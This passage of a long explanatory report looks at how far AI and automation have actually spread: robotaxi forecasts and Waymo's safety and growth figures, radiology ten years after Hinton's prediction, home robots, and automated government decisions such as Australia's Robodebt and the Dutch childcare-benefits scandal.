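The strong reading is wrong, at least for individuals. Thousands of participants in the two experiments went without ranked feeds or without Facebook, and leaving Facebook made people slightly happier on average. It is less certain that a whole society could withdraw as easily, because people lose more by leaving when everyone else stays. Australia's age limit is a partial test because, if it works, most of a teenager's friends will be off the platforms too.

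## Driverless cars after fifteen years of forecasts

Driving is a harder test of how quickly people and governments will let software act alone than choosing videos for a feed, because a car that misjudges a junction can kill someone, while a dull video wastes a few seconds. Passengers in a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, choose the destination and leave the driving to the car. Executives have been promising such cars since about 2012, long enough to compare the promises with what happened.

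### The forecasts and their outcomes

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | 2017 | Some Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver from 2017; driverless rides opened to the public there in October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Nissan sold only driver-assistance systems |
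| August 2016 | Ford | A large taxi service using cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its partner Argo AI in 2022 without launching one |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Human drivers provided nearly all of them |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
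| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's driverless-car project | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 4,000 cars and just over 500,000 trips a week in 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with staff in the cars |

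These famous forecasts came from people with a reason to sound confident in front of investors, so they are not a fair sample of expert opinion. Optimism was common, though. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that early forecasts placed mass adoption in the 2020s. It projects that large robotaxi services will remain limited to select cities for another decade and that, through 2035 and beyond, most new private cars will offer driver assistance rather than full autonomy.

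The first public service, in one city, opened about three years later than Brin had forecast. Waymo's forecast of widespread use was much less accurate. The company expected to provide a million trips a day, or seven million a week, but four years after the deadline it was providing about 500,000 a week.

### What held the cars back

Most driving is routine, but a large fleet regularly meets unusual situations. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, so an event that occurs once in a million miles happens to them about fifty times a quarter. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep running into new situations that they have no script to handle. Examples in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* include cars driving into flooded streets in Georgia and Texas,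 shutting down during a power cut in San Francisco and disrupting traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. In May 2026, one car carried a couple through a freeway construction zone and sped up as police chased it.

A human driver who has never seen a flooded underpass can usually work out that it is dangerous. Waymo's engineers can correct a mistake across the whole fleet with one software update, but until they do, every car is liable to make the same mistake. Three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, in the autumn of 2026.

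The cars also need preparation for each new city, where staff first drive the streets to map them and test the system. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months. The service areas are still small. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg figures that range from about 50 square miles in Houston to 350 in Phoenix. The areas total roughly 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of US land area, though far more than 0.05% of Americans live there.

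The cars also need some human help. In California, they stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff 161,824 times between July and September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about one stop every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter, so unless the software improves, Waymo will need more remote help as its fleet drives more miles.

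Waymo also needs permission in each place it operates. Early in 2026 it could test in New York City with a human operator, but the city had no rules for a service without one. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls where driverless cars may operate, while the Public Utilities Commission approves passenger services. In August the commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, but in November the DMV banned it from every freeway in the state.

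Waymo had problems on freeways before the ban. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones, recalled almost 3,900 cars in June to correct the software, and started again in late July. The incident near Burlingame came next, along with another in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) quotes the DMV calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", although nobody had been hurt in the construction-zone incidents. Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas.

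### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Even a very safe driverless car takes a long time to prove itself, because fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of their driving n miles without a death would be

P = e^(−λn)

where λ is the death rate per mile. To be 95% confident that the cars are safer, a company has to drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5%. That happens when λn is about 3.0, so n is 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND published this calculation in 2016. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years.

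Waymo had driven 171 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 271 million by the end of June 2026, just short of the distance the simplest test requires. The test also requires a record without deaths, which Waymo does not have. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. A fair comparison has to count this death because the human rate also includes deaths that somebody else caused. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

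The calculation also treats all the miles as if one driver had driven them. Waymo changes its software and moves into new cities, so miles from quiet Phoenix streets in 2022 are weaker evidence of how its cars will handle a Florida storm in 2026. Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are far more common.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes quarterly safety figures that compare its crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The estimate is based mainly on police records. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026 for five cities. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about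 1,020. Its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

The largest difference was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had an estimated 404.

An 82% reduction over so many miles is very unlikely to be chance, but the comparison has weaknesses. Waymo produces it, and the human crash rate is partly an estimate because people don't report some minor crashes to the police. The human rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis make streets safer, but it does not show that they drive better than a sober, careful person. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, has long argued that Waymo has driven too few miles to establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

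Waymo's figures also look better because its cars often drive empty. Nearly half of its miles in California that summer had no passenger, while an ordinary car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. This can't explain most of the gap, however, because an empty car is just as dangerous to pedestrians, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer.

Other data support this. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal records for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but that Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling. In its filings to California, which count any contact, however slight, Waymo reported 201 collisions between July and September 2026, down from 291 in the previous quarter, even though its cars drove 18% further.

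Waymo has come under investigation despite its good average safety record. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars after several passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The next month, federal investigators announced an inquiry into similar incidents in Austin. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Bloomberg that new software had addressed the problem but was not a total fix, because every situation with a bus is different.

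On the day of the Austin announcement, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and federal investigators opened an inquiry about a week later. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to about 6 before the collision, and Mawakana claimed that a human driver could not have done as well. That may be true, but it was the company's own judgement, made while the federal inquiry was still open. Federal regulators also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin.

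Regulators may be rational to act on single incidents. Freeway construction workers are a tiny share of the people Waymo's cars pass, so a serious danger to them might barely change the overall injury rate.

### Did the growth hold?

Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026. That is a tenfold rise, or 3.32 doublings, in 22 months, so rides doubled about every 6.6 months on average.

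Waymo's growth had already slowed within that period. Levin reports in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* that the company reached 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025. Until then, weekly rides had doubled about every 4.7 months, but the next doubling took 11 months.

In February 2026 Mawakana predicted more than one million paid rides a week by the end of the year. If rides had doubled every 6.6 months, Waymo would have reached about 1.2 million a week by early December. Yet the latest national figure, in Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) on 3 December, was "more than 500,000", across 15 markets. The company may not have announced a newer number, since IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* traces the same figure to a company statement from June.

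California's official data provide a better check. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but at that rate rides take about 20 months to double. The weekly figure was also only 8% above April's peak. In July and August, when the cars were mostly off the freeways, Waymo completed only around 288,000 rides a week.

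At the start of September, more than 2,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars were in California. If its cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo was providing about 650,000 rides a week nationwide, based on the state data. The actual number was probably lower, because many of the services outside California were new. To reach a million a week by the end of December, Waymo would have had to increase weekly rides by more than half in three months, during which its freeway service stopped for the second time.

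A shortage of cars could explain slow growth, and Waymo intends to buy many more. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the current rate of about 125 rides per car per week, 20,000 cars would provide 2.5 million rides a week.

But the extra driving in California has mostly been without passengers. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo drove 18% more miles there than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. The share of miles with no rider on board rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the return to freeways may have left them badly distributed. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the fleet has outgrown demand,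 buying more cars will not bring back the earlier pace, at least at current prices.

Expansion is also expensive. Waymo is part of Other Bets, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. Waymo has to buy, charge, clean and repair more cars to carry many more people, whereas Instagram could give every user a ranked feed by changing a setting. Waymo can afford to expand for a while because it raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in the autumn.

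### A small share of all journeys

At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo provides about 26 million a year. Uber counted roughly 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or about 520 for each Waymo ride, although Uber's figure is worldwide and includes deliveries. Waymo's share is even smaller when private cars are included. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo accounts for about 200 million of them, or about one mile in 16,000.

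A robotaxi ride already involves the high delegation that the middle reading of "dominate" requires. Waymo even lets 13- to 17-year-olds ride without an adult in eight areas, with a parent's permission. But the service lacks reach and depth. The reverse is true of chat assistants, which most Americans have tried, though they usually decide for themselves what to do with the answer.

Whether that changes by 2036 depends mainly on which recent growth rate continues. If rides grow by 50% a year, as they did in California, Waymo will provide about 1.5 billion in 2036, or between four and five for each American, and robotaxis will remain an occasional convenience. If rides double every 11 months, as they did nationally up to March 2026, Waymo will provide about 50 billion, or nearly three a week for each American, and robotaxis will be one of the main ways Americans travel. The California figures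 and the missed target make an outcome closer to the first more likely, but the record covers only a few years and one company.

### Robots in the home

Home robots need no city permit, but homes are harder to standardise than roads, and general-purpose robots have barely entered them. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for household chores, and promised the first American deliveries in 2026. 1X planned for its staff to operate the robot remotely, with the owner's permission, for chores it had not yet learned. Even 10,000 deliveries by late 2026 would have put a NEO in fewer than one in 10,000 of the country's roughly 130 million households. By contrast, 13% of US adults have a robot vacuum with AI features. A vacuum does one job on a flat floor, costs far less than a humanoid, and usually fails only in minor ways, such as missing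 a corner or getting stuck under the sofa.

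## Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

AI has missed a deadline in medicine that is as well known as any for driverless cars. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to The New Republic, he argued that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed and that he found the argument compelling.

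The ten years ran out in November 2026, so it is now possible to score the forecast.

### What Hinton got right and wrong

Hinton's prediction was about reading images, and it has partly come true. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* reports that some AI tools interpret images as well as qualified radiologists, and occasionally better. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, is more cautious in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, where he says AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist or an emergency doctor at reading emergency chest and bone images, but not as good as a specialist.

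The forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a stricter test of the forecast, which is whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, leaving aside any law that requires a trained doctor. Deep learning can't do this, so the forecast fails that test.

Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done real harm. After medical school, an American radiologist needs a year of general medicine, four years of radiology and usually one or two more in a subspecialty. If hospitals had stopped taking radiology trainees in 2017, almost no new radiologists would have finished training from about 2022. Since hospitals take somewhat over a thousand trainees a year, the country would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists.

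Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

Hinton explained his mistake more fully in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). His picture of the profession came from a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that involved only reading scans. He also hadn't considered that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

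### More tools and more radiologists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical AI tools before companies can sell them. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 on the agency's list in September 2026, 1,230 of them for radiology. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Some of the radiology tools clean up images or move urgent cases to the front of the queue rather than interpret scans.

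As Lee and Youn (2026) point out, authorised tools are not necessarily adopted, and the data on adoption are patchy. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a 2022 survey of 491 hospital leaders, radiologists and other staff, in which 44% said they used AI imaging tools for clinical purposes. A later survey of 43 health systems, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*, found that 90% had deployed imaging AI at least partially. Those 43 were mostly large organisations, so the figure for all hospitals is probably lower. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of 2,203 hospitals used AI of some kind in 2025, but that figure includes software for paperwork.

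These surveys measure only reach. None of them recorded how many scans AI helps to read.

Hospitals kept hiring radiology staff. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). The clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

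Pay has risen too. Gans cites an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so the real increase was only about 9%. Fortune (2026) gives a higher figure of $571,000 for 2025. The shortage extends to the technologists who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area needs 600 more of them.

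### Reading scans is about a third of the job

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to the writer Deena Mousa, whose work Gans cites. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teach, and check that colleagues have ordered the right examination. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology.

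If software took over all diagnosis and did it perfectly, a department of 30 radiologists would have enough work for 20. But if the number of scans rose by half and the other tasks grew in proportion, the department would need all 30. José Luis del Cura, who heads a radiology department in northern Spain, says AI has often increased the demand for radiologists' reports.

Scans might not rise by half, because scanners are expensive, some scans expose patients to radiation, and many people have no reason to be scanned. AI could also take over some of the other tasks. The calculation shows only that automating a task can leave most of the job in place.

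Existing tools don't automate even that third. Most answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens to cover a modest part of a day's work, and would have to know which to use.

### Why a tool may do worse at the next hospital

A tool can lose accuracy at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the developer's data. Buyers often can't check this in advance. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a review of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Only 56% of the devices had clinical performance studies available when the FDA cleared them.

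Evidence of benefit to patients is much scarcer. Researchers looked for it across 1,357 devices and found that companies or hospitals had tested just three for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. Most devices reach the market by a route that requires the maker to show only substantial equivalence to an existing device.

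Even a tool that works equally well everywhere can be much less useful in one place than another. Take an invented tool that catches 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it:

| Per 1,000 people scanned | Emergency department | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 9 |
| False alarms | 40 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 15% |

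In the screening clinic, a doctor has to rule out five or six false alarms for every real case. Palazón says AI currently creates more work than it saves, citing software that mistakes a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour.

Having a doctor check every result is only a partial solution. In Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler, a medical AI executive, says it is difficult to get radiologists to accept the software's answer whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong. Less experienced radiologists are more likely to go along with a wrong AI reading. Giving AI the easy scans could make this problem worse, because trainees learn by reading thousands of them.

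### Who gets paid and who takes the blame

Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over, divides its payment for a scan into one part for the equipment and staff and another for a doctor's interpretation. A hospital that replaced the doctor with software would generally lose the second part.

Automated diagnosis would also need someone to accept liability. A radiologist who misreads a scan usually harms one patient, but a fault in widely used software could harm thousands before anyone noticed. Gans reports that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis for that reason. The radiologist Ángel Morales says the EU's AI law requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI and rules out autonomous clinical decisions. But that law dates from 2024, so it can't explain why hospitals kept their radiologists before then.

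It is hard to tell how much these barriers have mattered so far. No tool could do a radiologist's whole job, so hospitals would have needed radiologists even if the payment and liability rules had been different. The rules will matter more if the software improves.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening provides some of the strongest evidence for AI in radiology. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. The trial included 105,934 women, according to *AI Radiology Accuracy* (Laurent, 2026).

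In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists read the mammograms.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower. False alarms did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

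Finding more cancers is not always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors discover between screening rounds after a clear result. The AI group had 12% fewer. The trial could show that AI support was no worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Whether fewer women will die is still unknown.

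A German field study of about 460,000 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found a similar benefit in ordinary clinics, where the cancer detection rate was about 18% higher with AI. But radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

In the Swedish trial, software decided whether a second radiologist would read each mammogram, but at least one radiologist read every one. Going from two readers to one for every woman would cut readings by 50%, so the trial's 44% reduction is close to the most a clinic can achieve while keeping a human reader. Any further large reduction would require letting software clear some women without a radiologist. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so copying the Swedish method would save them far less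 work.

### Software that diagnoses without a doctor

Eye screening is a better test of software that is allowed to act alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs. In the trial of 900 people with diabetes behind the authorisation, the software caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

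The product also overcame the barriers of payment and liability. American insurers have had a billing code for this type of screening since 2021, and the maker carries malpractice insurance for the software's diagnoses.

Even so, clinics were slow to use it. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford University examined US insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found only two kinds of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims each, one of which was eye screening. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have regular eye checks. Claims data miss some use, and use may have grown a lot since 2023. But for at least five years after the FDA allowed the software to be used without a doctor's reading, clinics used it for very few of the people it could have helped.

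A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, fit the photographs into a short appointment and arrange specialist care for patients who need it. Eye doctors report similar obstacles to AI in general. *Global perspectives of ophthalmologists on artificial intelligence adoption in clinical practice* found that only 7.2% of respondents used AI regularly. The barrier respondents cited most often was a lack of knowledge or training, followed by cost.

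### Do the old tools say much about today's models?

Most of this evidence comes from specialised software trained on labelled images to do one task. Today's general models can take in many kinds of images and text and write a report, so they might remove the need for a separate tool for each finding. If so, the slow progress since 2016 would be a poor guide to the next ten years.

This is a serious objection, and the comparisons so far don't settle it. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on 50 difficult cases. Specialist radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30%. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so that gap may have shrunk or closed. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that the journal Science published a paper in September 2026 on a general medical-imaging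 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even good results on selected cases wouldn't show how well a model performs on an ordinary day's scans, most of which are normal.

Newer versions of AI software don't always get better at finding the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two generations of the same mammography software. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram, in which case no model could have found them. A general model that also read the patient's history might do better than this specialised software.

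A better model would also need authorisation. Mesko reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI or a large language model, although patients already ask chat assistants for medical advice. In August the agency published a discussion paper, which is not yet policy, on how it might regulate such devices. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests testing them somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. Requirements would be stricter for devices that act more independently or whose errors could do more harm. The most independent devices the paper considers include ones that prescribe medication on their own, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*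 (2026).

General models therefore make it more likely that AI will read most scans by 2036, but they do much less to speed up trials, changes to insurance and the reorganisation of clinics. Students have to plan around this uncertainty now, because someone who starts medical school in 2026 and chooses radiology will finish training in 2036 or 2037.

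## Government decisions made by software

When a government agency adopts software that makes decisions about people, everyone the agency pays or taxes is subject to those decisions, including people who have never used a chat assistant. They have no choice in the matter, whereas a clinic can decline to buy new software and a commuter can choose not to take a robotaxi.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated process, based on a simple arithmetic rule, to claim back benefits it believed it had overpaid. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023) in Adelaide, stressed that the scheme used no AI and that its problems came from human decisions applied on a large scale. Robodebt is still relevant to AI because its power came from the agency's authority over claimants, which a more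 sophisticated system would also have.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Claimants reported those earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, while the tax office held yearly totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme combined the two:

1. It took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
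2. It spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If the person did not provide it, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose a fruit packer is employed by one company all year. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 busy fortnights and claims no benefits. In the other 13, she has no work or pay and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified benefit rule, she would lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earned above A$100 in a fortnight. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

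Her tax record shows A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income, her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$50. The system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, a false debt of A$5,850.

Robodebt's income averaging would have worked for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to its errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

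LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that the scheme also effectively shifted the burden of proof from Centrelink to claimants, who had to show that they owed nothing. Some of the alleged debts dated back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips that were several years old.

Automation made it possible to do this to far more people. The older system flagged about 300,000 mismatches a year, but staff had time to investigate only about 20,000. The automated system could send roughly 20,000 notices a week.

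### The people and the money

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by reducing their later benefits and taking money from their tax refunds and bank accounts.

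Some of these people had been paid incorrectly. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) mentions about 13,000 who owed something but had paid more than their true debt. The government had no legal basis for any debt that rested only on averaging, even when the person did owe money.

Many people suffered serious financial hardship and distress. The court also referred to many documented cases of deaths connected to Robodebt claims, and the 2026 settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

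### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with benefits law. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, told ministers in February 2015 that the law would need to change. But the proposal to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging, and falsely said that the government would assess income the same way as before. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme.

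By the end of 2016, the press and the public were complaining about false debts. The department paused the system in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it. In *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017), the Ombudsman criticised the system's usability, transparency and testing but concluded that it complied with the law. The department then restarted it.

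The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services in 2015. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a successful appeal did little to help other claimants. The scheme ended only after claimants challenged it in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Two months later the government stopped claiming debts based on averaging alone.

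The government then refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. A second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026, is worth up to A$548.5 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose an individual assessment will start receiving payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had expected.

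### What the Royal Commission recommended

In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, into Robodebt. The commission reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

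The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. It said people should have a clear way to challenge a decision, agencies should explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* reports that the government accepted both recommendations, but an opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) was still arguing for rules of this kind.

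Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, thought the commission's main message was that a human should have been in the loop. A conscientious official might well have noticed that the fruit packer had no work for half the year, but one who had to follow the averaging rule would have reached the same unlawful result as the software. The legal scholar Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

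### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score between 0 and 1. The model based its scores on patterns in earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why an application had scored highly.

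The Dutch data protection authority found that, from March 2016 to October 2018, the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model amounted to racial profiling. The model also picked out low-income families more often.

Harsh rules made the consequences of a check much worse. Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, and repayments for several years could total tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019.

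The model was only one cause of the scandal. In some of the worst cases, officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped payments to its customers as a group. Some parents would therefore have been ruined even if the authority had never used a risk score.

A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. Rutte's party won the election in March 2021, and he stayed in office until 2024. The state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

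### Slow to adopt and slow to stop

Government agencies are often slow to adopt new technology. A committee of the British Parliament reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28% of central government computer systems were outdated, and warned that old systems and poor data were holding back AI. Robodebt avoided these problems because it needed only two sets of records the government already had and a division by 26. It went from idea to working scheme in less than a year.

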